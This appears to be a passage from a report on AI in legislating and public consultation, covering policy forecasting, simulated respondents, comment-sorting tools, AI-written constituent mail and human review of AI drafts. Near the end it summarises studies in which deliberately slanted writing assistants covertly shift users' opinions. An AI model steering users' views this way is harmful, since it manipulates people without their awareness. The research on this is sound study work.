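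Vivalt warns that studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast. A low average error may also mean little for safety rules, because they often aim to prevent rare events. Suppose that 5 million tenants live with gas boilers, 20 of them die each year, and inspections would save 10. The rule's effect would be about 0.001 standard deviations. A forecast that inspections would save nobody would be off by only 0.001 and look nearly perfect on this scale, but it would lead the agency to drop a rule worth $30 million a year.

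Models forecast better when they are given the relevant evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specialised model to predict which of China's flexible workers would enrol in a pension. Much of the improvement came from giving the model each province's pension rules and statistical estimates of how various factors affect enrolment. Those estimates came from conventional economics, so an agency that used such a model in place of its economists would still need someone to produce them.

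Predicting whether a policy will pass, and whom it will help or hurt, is a different task. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports tests of this on 1,260 AI policies, using only evidence from before each decision. Training a model for the task worked better than having several copies of a model play stakeholders, such as a union and an employer, and talk to each other. These simulated debates didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

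### Simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers questions as a member of the public would. A researcher gives the model a profile, such as a married 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, then asks it a survey question. The researcher repeats this for thousands of profiles and adds up the answers. The method is cheap. For *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) produced 60,360 simulated interviews for about $300.

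Some early results were impressive. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The high correlation means that the model could tell strong effects from weak ones, but its estimates of their sizes could still have been wrong, and a benefit-cost analysis needs accurate sizes.

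Tests against ordinary opinion surveys have gone less well. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a leading model from March 2026, the profiles of 2,012 real people in Singapore. Its average answers were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, and a simulated person gave the same answer as the real one only around 40 per cent of the time. The simulated answers also varied too little. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, real Singaporeans rated benefits fraud 2.51 on average. The simulated average was 1.00, so practically every simulated person chose the strictest answer.

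Simulated respondents can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models with a simple table of how people of the same age, sex, education and so on usually answer. No model beat the table at predicting an individual's answer, and on questions about values in 63 countries the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67 per cent in the simulated answers. The larger models in the test had the same problem. A minister who relied on such a simulation would see a large partisan split over banking and might drop a reform that both sides would have accepted.

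A model estimates a group's opinions more accurately if the researcher asks about the group directly. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared this method with having the model play members of the group one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and 84 questions about US policy. Asking what share of, say, conservative white women would choose each answer came closer to the real survey in 77 per cent of cases, and it took far fewer queries.

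Even then, an agency should compare the result with a cheap alternative that uses real data. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) tested two small models on 30 European countries and found that the average of neighbouring countries' real survey results was a better guide to a country's views than any of the simulations.

Researchers can make simulated people more realistic by training a model on real people's answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues report clear gains from training on 210 past experiments, even for studies that were not in the training data. But a model that imitates people well may still fail to predict how a policy would change their behavior.

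*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, in Ghana and Sweden. In the part of the Swedish trial held out for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and minus 5 points.

The researchers then trained the models on data from a fifth of the trial's participants instead. The simulated vaccination rates now matched the real ones closely, but the models put the effect of the payment at 1.6 to 2.8 points. They had mostly learned the chance result of that small sample, in which the raw difference was 1.6 points. A health ministry that checked only whether the rates matched would have trusted the simulation and underestimated the payment's effect.

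Vivalt's much better results came from using newer models and asking for the effect directly instead of simulating each participant. It isn't clear which change matters more. For now, simulated respondents are useful for finding confusing survey questions or trying out a leaflet before real people see it. They cannot replace a public consultation, partly because people who respond to one often know things the government does not.

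### How well does Consult sort real responses?

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. To handle them, the Incubator for AI, a government team, built Consult, the tool that sorted the water review's submissions in two hours. Consult first proposes a list of themes for each question. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns one or more themes to every response. On the five-step scale, the list is degree 3, but the assignments are closer to degree 4 because each one stands unless somebody changes it.

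In the fullest test, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. The Congressional Research Service has published far less detail about its test of bill summaries. The evaluation mainly measures the AI tool, Consult, by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If a reviewer marks a response as "cost" and "rent rises" and Consult finds only "cost", the score is 0.67.

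| | Same themes exactly | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

The scores are encouraging, but they don't establish the Incubator's conclusion that Consult was at least as good as a human process, because the reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own. If two reviewers each keep 80 per cent of the labels and change the rest independently, only about 64 per cent of the labels will be kept by both. The reviewers will therefore agree with each other less often than each agrees with Consult, even if every change was justified. Officials also revised the themes between the two halves of the test, and only Consult's score comes from the later half.

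Consult's scores varied widely with the test conditions on a separate set of responses from a campaign website. It scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers in the first half of that test and 0.86 against one reviewer in the second. A fairer test would have people label the responses using the same final list of themes, without seeing Consult's answers.

Some of the evaluation's results are reassuring. Consult did equally well on responses from people with and without disabilities, which matters in a consultation about disability benefits. Its errors were usually omissions. Reviewers added 19,047 themes but removed only 6,498.

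The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that, in the water review, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to match. A tool that matched each group 55 per cent of the time, independently, would match at least one of them 80 per cent of the time. The F1 scores are a better comparison and show a smaller lead for Consult, at 0.79 and 0.82 compared with 0.74 between the two groups.

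No tool could reach a perfect score, because experts disagree about what a response means. Britain's Department for Transport encountered this problem when it evaluated a similar tool it had built with the Alan Turing Institute. The department wrote in its report, as quoted by Highways Magazine, that "Ground truth is slippery in qualitative analysis".

### The CDC's tool for public comments

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a generative AI tool that labels each comment on a proposed rule as supporting it, opposing it or neutral. The CDC's parent department, HHS, describes the tool in an entry in its inventory of AI uses, *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*. CDC staff began the project in July 2023, when the agency proposed a change to its foreign quarantine rules. They chose a generative model because a classifier trained on the arguments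 about one rule may not work on the next. The entry gives no accuracy figures and lists the tool as still in "Implementation and Assessment", so outsiders have much less evidence for judging it than they have for Consult.

The agency also needs to know what significant points the comments raise more than whether they support or oppose the rule, because its job is to answer those points. If a doctor supports a quarantine rule but explains that one of its tests gives false results in young children, the label "supports" is correct but omits the problem with the test. The CDC has another tool that sorts comments by topic, and according to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*, staff still review every comment afterwards. This protects against missing arguments, provided staff read the comments as carefully as they did before they had the software.

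### How grouping can lose the decisive argument

Suppose the boiler rule draws 12,000 comments. Seven thousand landlords complain about the cost, and 4,999 tenants write in support. The last comment comes from a heating engineer, who says that the pressure test in the rule cracks a seal in one common type of boiler. If she is right, some inspections will cause leaks, and the rule may prevent 7 deaths instead of 10, which could reverse the result of the analysis.

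Software that groups comments can lose the engineer's. One comment in 12,000 is too rare to become a theme, so the model may label it "safety" and group it with those of the thousands of tenants who want the rule for their own safety. A tool that records only support and opposition would count her as one more opponent. The decision-maker then reads that landlords worry about costs and tenants about safety, which is true but leaves out the engineer's point. DOGE's SweetREX, which was meant to group comments for lawyers to choose from, carried the same risk.

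Ordinary accuracy checks are unlikely to reveal the loss. If officials reread a random 1,000 of the 12,000 comments, they have about an 8 per cent chance of finding the engineer's. In the Consult evaluation, reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of responses, or roughly 3,200, as making a point that no theme covered. The Incubator reasonably took this low figure as a sign that no common theme was missing, but a decisive argument could be among those 3,200. The Incubator also excluded themes with less than 5 per cent of responses when it checked whether Consult ranked the themes correctly, because small themes rarely change the overall picture.

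This is a sensible way to find out what most people think, but an agency also has to find the few comments that contain new facts. During the water review, officials used Consult but also read stakeholders' responses in full. Officials who did this would read the engineer's comment if she wrote for a trade association, but perhaps not if she wrote from her own email address.

To find what the grouping leaves out, an agency could also have a language model go through every comment again and pick out those that report a measurement, describe a defect or dispute a figure in the impact analysis. Officials would then read those comments themselves. Sorting the water review's responses cost only £240, so a second pass should be affordable.

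The agency would still need to know how many important comments this search misses. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests running such tools on the comments from past rules and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis. Staff already know which of those comments mattered, so they can count how many the software misses. If it misses even a few, they should keep reading all the comments themselves, because a court can strike down a rule over a single significant comment the agency failed to answer.

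## What does AI change in the mail between citizens and representatives?

US agencies must answer the significant comments on a proposed rule, but no similar law requires legislators to answer letters. Their offices try to anyway, despite the volume. Congress receives more than 81 million calls a year from constituents, according to testimony in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). That is about 600 per member every working day, not counting email.

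Through constituent mail, representatives learn what voters care about and help individuals in disputes with government agencies, which congressional offices call casework. One letter can serve both purposes. For example, a veteran might ask for help because his disability payment stopped after the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sent a form to his old address, and add his opinion that the VA needs more staff.

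Mishandling a constituent's case can leave him unable to pay his rent, which is far more serious than miscounting his opinion and putting a tally off by one. Norma Torres, a California Democrat, told a hearing that her office had recovered over $23 million for constituents by August 2025. She regards the sum as a sign of how often agencies fail people.

### A letter's way through the office

*How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* describes the usual route, and AI can now help at most points along it.

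1. **Sorting.** An aide checks that the bus driver lives in the district, then sends the payment problem to a caseworker and the opinion to a legislative assistant. Some congressional staff sort mail with AI, according to the *Washington Post* investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer.
2. **Tagging.** Someone logs the letter with similar ones, perhaps as "veterans, supports more staff". If software gives the whole letter that tag, the driver gets a polite reply about the VA's budget and still no payment.
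3. **Drafting.** The aide finds an existing reply or writes a new one. Offices already draft form letters with generative AI, as Ward (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told the House. For casework, the staff guide *AI Tools for Casework* suggests having a model turn a summary of the case into an inquiry to the agency or an update for the constituent, which staff then correct. This is degree 3 on the five-step scale.
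4. **Approval.** A person reads the draft and sends it in the representative's name.
5. **Recording.** The office's database keeps the letter, the tag and the reply. In 92 per cent of offices, staff also write a "mail report" that summarises what people are writing about, so a wrong tag can reach the representative as public opinion.

House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' personal information into a chatbot. Staff may use a model to draft the reply to the bus driver, but only if they leave out anything that identifies him. This is difficult because casework consists largely of personal information. Even with his name deleted, the letter can still identify him if it says that he drove the only school bus in a named village.

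Many staff don't know the rule. One Republican aide told the *Post* that constituent data was off limits but he didn't know all the rules. Nobody interviewed could name a case of formal discipline. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson says staff at every training she has given on Capitol Hill were unsure what was permitted. Many state legislatures have no AI rules at all. Amber Hulse, the South Dakota senator who writes bills with AI, also uses it for constituent email.

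A few approved vendors run the databases that hold the letters. Ward, who leads the House's digital service, wants to move the letters into a store that the House controls, so that members could let other companies' AI tools work on them. He has a good reason, since one member permanently lost all constituent records through a vendor's technical failings. But if more tools have access, the bus driver's medical history could leak from more places. Wilson wants faster approval for low-risk software, but would keep the full security review for anything that handles constituents' data.

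### Can legislators tell who wrote a letter?

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators answer AI-written mail as readily as human-written mail. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. A program sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators, four to five each.

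Legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the human-written emails and 15.4 per cent of those written by GPT-3, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). The response rates were almost identical for emails about guns and health, but GPT-3's was about 4 percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

A campaign could easily make up the overall difference by sending more letters. A thousand student letters would bring 173 replies, and GPT-3 would need about 1,120 letters to get as many, but the extra 120 would cost almost nothing.

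The experiment has two limits. A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, because some offices try to answer everything. The students' letters were also made up, so the experiment only compared one kind of fake letter with another. A real resident who complains about the closed bridge on her road might get more replies than either kind.

Some legislators noticed flaws in the AI-written letters. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father, and others lacked any detail about the district. These clues are much less useful now, because language models have improved greatly since 2020 and can add local street names on request.

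### Mass campaigns

Organisers flooded officials with messages before they had language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. One campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of the comments, and a single student who supported net neutrality submitted about 7 million with a script. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6 per cent of the comments were unique.

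In a more recent case, Southern California's air pollution authority voted in June 2025 on rules that would add fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. The authority expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Its board usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but this time it got more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. A consultant had organised the emails through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI help with writing. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

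Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* report, overstates the evidence in its headline. The report says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge such rules in court, and many opponents at the meeting worried about the cost.

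It is also unclear how many of the emails were forged. When the authority asked a small sample of the senders to confirm their messages, only five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. That is alarming, but five replies are too few to judge 20,000 emails by. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4 per cent, which could well be genuine. The board would have learned much more by phoning 200 randomly chosen senders.

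The evidence of forgery is firmer near San Francisco. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites a *San Francisco Chronicle* investigation, which confirmed that at least ten emails to another air board were sent in the names of people who had not consented. The Sierra Club is a party to these disputes, but the confirmation comes from the newspaper. Forgery doesn't require AI, but AI makes it harder to detect because the letters no longer share the same wording.

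Mass-produced letters can also express sincere views. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes Objector, a British service that scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objecting and writes the letter. Its founders, a couple in Kent, had spent hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a nearby building into a mosque. A neighbour with two jobs and no time for that work can now object as well as they did. The planning office gets more letters, but each may come from a real person who agrees with what it says.

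### What AI-written letters leave out

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal rules and asked language models how proposed rules should change. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched what real people had said. The models' criticisms were more general than people's, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not solve the problem.

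A low match is not bad in itself, since a model might raise a good point that everyone else missed. The lack of first-hand experience is more serious, because officials can't get that experience elsewhere. Whether a letter includes it depends on what the user types. A nurse who tells a chatbot what happened on her ward last winter will get a letter about it, but if she types only "write a comment against this staffing rule", the model won't have her experience to draw on.

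### When AI writes both the letter and the answer

Suppose the bus driver types this into a chatbot: "My disability payment stopped in March. They sent the form to my old address. Tell her the VA needs more people." The chatbot turns these 21 words into a 400-word letter about the nation's debt to its veterans. At the representative's office, another model condenses the letter to "Veteran, supports more VA staff" and drafts a warm reply.

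His 21 words contained all the information about him in the letter, and the model added the rest of the text. The old address was the one fact that could have helped the office restore his payment, and either model might have left it out. The office would have learned more, and learned it faster, by reading his own words.

Letters also no longer show how much the sender cares. Kreps and Kriner point out that the effort of writing used to show this, especially when many people made the same point. With AI, a letter produced in ten seconds now looks like one that took an evening.

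Information is lost in the other direction too. If a model writes the reply from the representative's past statements, the driver learns what the representative used to think. She might have changed her mind if she had read about the form.

AI agents could remove even more. According to Keeping Pace, a newsletter, lobbyists and advocacy groups already use agents to deal with Congress, although no parliament has formally approved agents for its own staff. If the driver told an agent to write to his representative whenever a bill affected veterans, the agent would choose both the bill and the argument. The representative would learn only that, on the day he set up the agent, the driver cared about veterans.

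AI can also draw out information instead of padding it. Boston is introducing a free tool called Open Feedback, which replies to a resident's comment with clarifying questions. A congressional office could do the same. If it asked the driver "Which form, and when did you move?", his answer would give his caseworker the details she needs.

### How do citizens judge a reply from AI?

The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* summarises two experiments that Kreps and Maurice Jakesch ran on this in 2023. In the first, participants judged four replies to a constituent's query: one written by a person with AI's help, one by AI under close human supervision, one by AI alone, and one that was either an ordinary human reply or a generic form letter. The researchers measured trust in the legislator with and without telling participants about AI's role.

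The GovLab concludes that AI can increase trust because it makes replies more personal and responsive. That is plausible, but much depends on what the AI replies are compared with. Almost any letter that mentions the constituent's problem, such as a driver's lost form, will do better than "Thank you for contacting my office". The result supports using AI in place of form letters, but is weaker evidence for replacing a caseworker who would have written back herself. Stanford HAI's summary of a talk by Kreps on this line of research stresses disclosure and human accountability for the message.

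People are much more hostile to the idea in general. Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told the House hearing that 80 per cent of 1,000 people surveyed found AI chatbots unacceptable for matters of substance. Both findings can be true, since someone may dislike the thought of a chatbot and still prefer the letter that answers the question. This tempts offices to use AI without disclosing it, but a constituent who finds out may doubt every earlier reply.

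### Faster help and easier access

AI probably does the most good in casework, often without the constituent using it directly. In New Jersey's call centres, a person still answers the phone but looks up the answer with an AI tool. Noveck, the state's chief AI strategist, said that the time to answer a call had fallen from 40 minutes to 3, though she credits several changes, not just the AI. Accuracy remains a concern. Asked about constituents' requests, Donfried advised offices to consult the Congressional Research Service before a chatbot, according to the Committee on House Administration.

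Pooling casework across congressional offices could help even people who never write to one. Fourteen House offices are testing CaseCompass, a tool that removes identities from their casework and groups it by agency and problem. An office that sees three cases of lost VA forms may assume they are unrelated. If the fourteen offices have forty such cases between them, the VA's address records are probably faulty, and Congress can press the agency to fix them for everyone.

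AI also benefits people whom the old system served badly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Congressional Hackathon Report*, on a 2024 event, recommends AI translation for letters and casework. The California committee notes that AI can be especially valuable to people with disabilities who want to take part in public decisions. A child's special education plan can run to 100 pages. Noveck's team worked with Californian families on tools that explain these plans, which can help parents write much better letters about them.

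AI also lets legislators invite more public input than their staff could read without it. Brazil's Senate takes citizens' questions for its hearings and uses AI to remove duplicates and group the rest. It received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024, so the average per hearing rose from 84 to 157. Staff told Noveck that senators now phone to ask where their list of questions is.

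### Would identity checks help?

One response is to look for AI-written text and discount it. Kreps and Kriner mention detectors that are right almost 90 per cent of the time. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of an office's 10,000 letters, and a detector is right about 90 per cent of each kind. It flags 900 AI letters and 900 human ones, so half of the flagged letters were written by people. Some of the AI letters may also express their senders' real views, such as one from a dyslexic man who told a chatbot exactly what he wanted to say. An office needs to know whether a real person sent the letter and means what it says, whatever they wrote it with.

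California's SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is closer to this idea (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). Under several of the state's public participation laws, an AI system no longer counts as a "person" who may comment or request records. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a human took part. People may still use AI for their own messages if they send roughly as many as a person normally would.

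Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud. The final text addresses much of the first objection by protecting people's own use of AI. The second objection still has force, because someone who copies one forged letter 20,000 times by hand does not break the ban. The law also lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide, but the committee describes these tools as checking images, audio and video, so they would not help with an email.

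A simpler check is to send each writer a copy of the message and ask for confirmation. This would have reached the three Californians who knew nothing about the emails sent in their names, provided the addresses were really theirs. Confirming has to be easy, though. Torres recalled that when the VA began requiring digital IDs, her office had to help veterans get cards they could carry. Nearly one in three working Americans has very few digital skills, she said, so people should also be able to confirm by phone. An unconfirmed letter can still contain a true and important fact, so staff should read it but leave it out of the count.

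### Counting people, or asking them

Offices could also count people instead of messages. If one resident sends forty emails about a gas furnace, the mail report would show one person. It could list people who wrote through a campaign separately from those who wrote unprompted. This would remove the advantage of sending many messages, but the people who write would still be unusual. In Neblo's survey, at most one person in five had contacted their member of Congress in the past year.

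A random survey reaches the other four, and it gives an assurance of accuracy that no number of letters can. With 1,000 randomly chosen residents, the result is usually within about 3 percentage points of the district's view, as long as the people who answer resemble those who don't.

Neblo goes further and invites a random sample of constituents to discuss an issue online with their representative. He reports that moderators removed none of the more than 1,400 first-round questions for abuse, and that no member lost standing with constituents by taking part. He contrasts the 94 per cent of participants who found the events very valuable with the 13 per cent of citizens who trust Congress. That comparison exaggerates the method's appeal, because different people answered different questions, and those who accept an invitation probably like the idea already. The main obstacle is that members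 lack the time and staff to hold such events regularly.

A survey would not have found the bus driver's lost form, because no pollster would have thought to ask about it. Representatives still need the mail for facts like this, but they can use surveys to count how many constituents hold a view. An office that announced it no longer tallied letters would remove most of the reason to forge them, and its staff would have more time to get the driver's payment restored.

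## Does checking by a human keep the decision in human hands?

When critics object to AI in lawmaking, nearly every government answers that a human reviews the output. British ministers point to a lead human drafter, the UAE promises that authority will stay with people, and DOGE stressed that agency teams would make all the decisions. HerCanberra's *Who's really in charge?* reports that the Australian politician Patrick Gorman told public servants that "AI is no longer optional" and that they are "personally accountable" for how they use it. The value of these assurances depends on what the reviewer does.

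### What a reviewer might do

A reviewer might catch errors, reconsider the policy choices or take responsibility for the text. They can do any one of these well and neglect the others.

The AI draft of the bill on stolen water meters gave the utility 30 days to install a new meter and required the household to file a police report first. A lawyer who checks the draft for errors notices that "customer" leaves out tenants and that a cross-reference points to the wrong section. To reconsider the policy, she would have to ask why a theft victim needs a police report and whether 30 days is too long. The legislator takes responsibility for the bill by putting his name on it, and he can do that without reading it.

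Catching errors doesn't lead reviewers to reconsider the policy, because they find errors by comparing the draft with something they can look up. They can check the water act to see whether section 5 exists, but nothing in the act or the draft shows that the police report could have been left out, since the draft contains only the version the model produced. Careful checking can even make that choice harder to reopen, because the bill looks finished once every reference is right.

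Some Transportation Department officials expected staff to do little more than monitor "AI-to-AI interactions", according to Tech Policy Press. Staff in that role might still catch a wrong citation, but they would have little chance to rethink a rule. A signature on the rule does not prove that the signer considered alternatives.

### How many errors survive a check?

Suppose an AI draft has 40 clauses, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious error, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of such errors. After review, each clause still has a 0.4 per cent chance of a serious error (2 per cent times 20 per cent). The chance that all 40 clauses are free of serious errors is 0.996 to the power of 40, or about 85 per cent, so the chance that at least one remains is about 15 per cent.

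The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Chance of an error in each clause | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% (no review) | 55% |
| 2% | 80% | 15% |
| 2% | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% | 18% |

Review helps a great deal, but rushing it can undo much of the benefit. If a hurried reviewer catches only half the errors, the risk more than doubles, to 33 per cent. Even with the careful reviewer, an office that produces ten such bills a year has about an 80 per cent chance that at least one contains a serious error.

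A better model doesn't necessarily make the law safer either. If its drafts have half as many errors but the reviewer relaxes and catches only half of them, the risk is 18 per cent, slightly higher than with the old model and the careful reviewer.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and are all equally easy to catch. But a model may make the same mistake about the meaning of "customer" in six clauses, which gives the reviewer six chances to notice it. A missing exception is much harder to see. The same calculation applies to human drafts, so the comparison between AI and human drafting depends on whether people check a machine's text as carefully as a colleague's.

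### Do officials trust AI too much or too little?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A lawyer might keep a wrong definition because a model wrote it, or overlook one because a model's check found no errors. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

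Kahn and colleagues measured both mistakes in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to these mistakes than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

The researchers think the cadets' training helped, although they cannot prove it. The result may not apply to reviewing a draft, because everyone in the experiment had answered before seeing the advice. An official who opens a finished draft has no answer of her own to compare it with, so she may be more likely to accept its mistakes.

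Reliable software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the worry that reviewers will relax as models improve.

Another experiment tested work closer to drafting. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that AI raised the quality of public-sector workers' answers in a document task by 17 per cent and their speed by 34 per cent, but that workers with AI did worse on questions about complex concepts. An office that looked only at the average might miss that its staff were doing worse on the questions where mistakes in a bill are most harmful.

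Among the risks of civil servants designing policy with AI, the OECD also lists selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. An official who suspects tenants of selling their own meters might approve the police report but appear properly sceptical by rejecting other suggestions. Counting how often staff overrule the AI would not reveal this problem.

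### How a default shifts the effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

A finished draft creates this kind of imbalance. Before it exists, someone who wants the bill to require a police report has to propose the requirement, write it and defend it. Once the model has included it, anyone who would object has to notice it, think of a replacement, rewrite the clause, check the references to it and explain the change to their boss. If a bill contains twelve such choices and each takes 20 minutes to rethink, reconsidering them all takes four hours, while accepting them takes no time.

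DOGE made the imbalance explicit in SweetREX by asking for longer reasons to keep a rule than to delete it. Most offices have no such instruction, but a milder imbalance arises whenever they start from a complete text.

The people who use AI may also be the least inclined to correct it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public workers in several countries, found that 75 per cent of users were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with under 40 per cent of non-users. If optimism makes people correct less, as in the labelling experiment, then review by an office's keenest AI users is a weaker check than it appears. Neither study tested this directly.

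### Can a writing assistant change its user's mind?

A reviewer can compare a draft with her own opinion only if the draft hasn't already changed that opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds of them wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as those who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The opinions expressed in the posts shifted by half a standard deviation on average.

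Their opinions moved too. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The shift was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but the task took only about six minutes. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced.

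*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models and 2,582 people. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Suggestions in favour of testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

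The other experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Neither warning them about the assistant's bias nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear whether a legislator's changed opinion would last until the vote.

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The AI assistant's suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out their own ideas, so the writers spent their effort judging and extending those suggestions. They felt in full control because they could edit everything. An official reviewing an AI draft can also change every word, but may never consider the ideas it leaves out.

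All these assistants had a deliberate slant, which a government would hope to avoid. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without a deliberate slant. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions, then gave them AI versions to edit until the text reflected their opinions. Participants edited the AI versions only 23 per cent of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

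Readers who did not know which texts were written with AI rated the AI-assisted writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales, though many of the writers said the AI had simply put their opinions better. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such distortions did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred.

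Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review is at best a weak safeguard against more opinionated political writing. Their participants had little at stake, though, and a legislator whose opponents will quote her may edit more carefully. "Extreme" is also hard to define for a clause about water meters. The result applies more directly to speeches and to memos that recommend a policy, which officials already write with AI.

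### What people learn by drafting

A drafter who writes the stolen-meter clause from scratch has to decide who reports the theft. She might phone the utility and learn that its meter readers discover most thefts, which makes a police report from the household pointless. If she starts from an AI draft that already requires the report, the requirement looks sensible and she has no reason to phone. When a committee member later asks why the report is necessary, she can offer only the explanation in the draft.

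Some experimental evidence supports the complaint from Congress, relayed by Engadget, that staff who draft with AI learn less about the issue. In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 900 people to write a policy essay in one of three ways. Some had to adopt AI text with minimal changes, some could use AI only after submitting their own position and an outline, and the rest worked without it. Each person wrote about either a ban on private cars in city centres or a four-day working week, then 15 to 20 minutes later wrote about the other topic without AI.

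In the main analysis of 659 people, those who had adopted AI text reasoned worse in the later essay than those who had never used AI, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale (0.28 standard deviations). People who had outlined their own position first did not fall below the no-AI group. The effect is small, and a gap that appears within the hour may not last. The outline group also had to compare, judge and rewrite, so the outline alone may not explain its better result.

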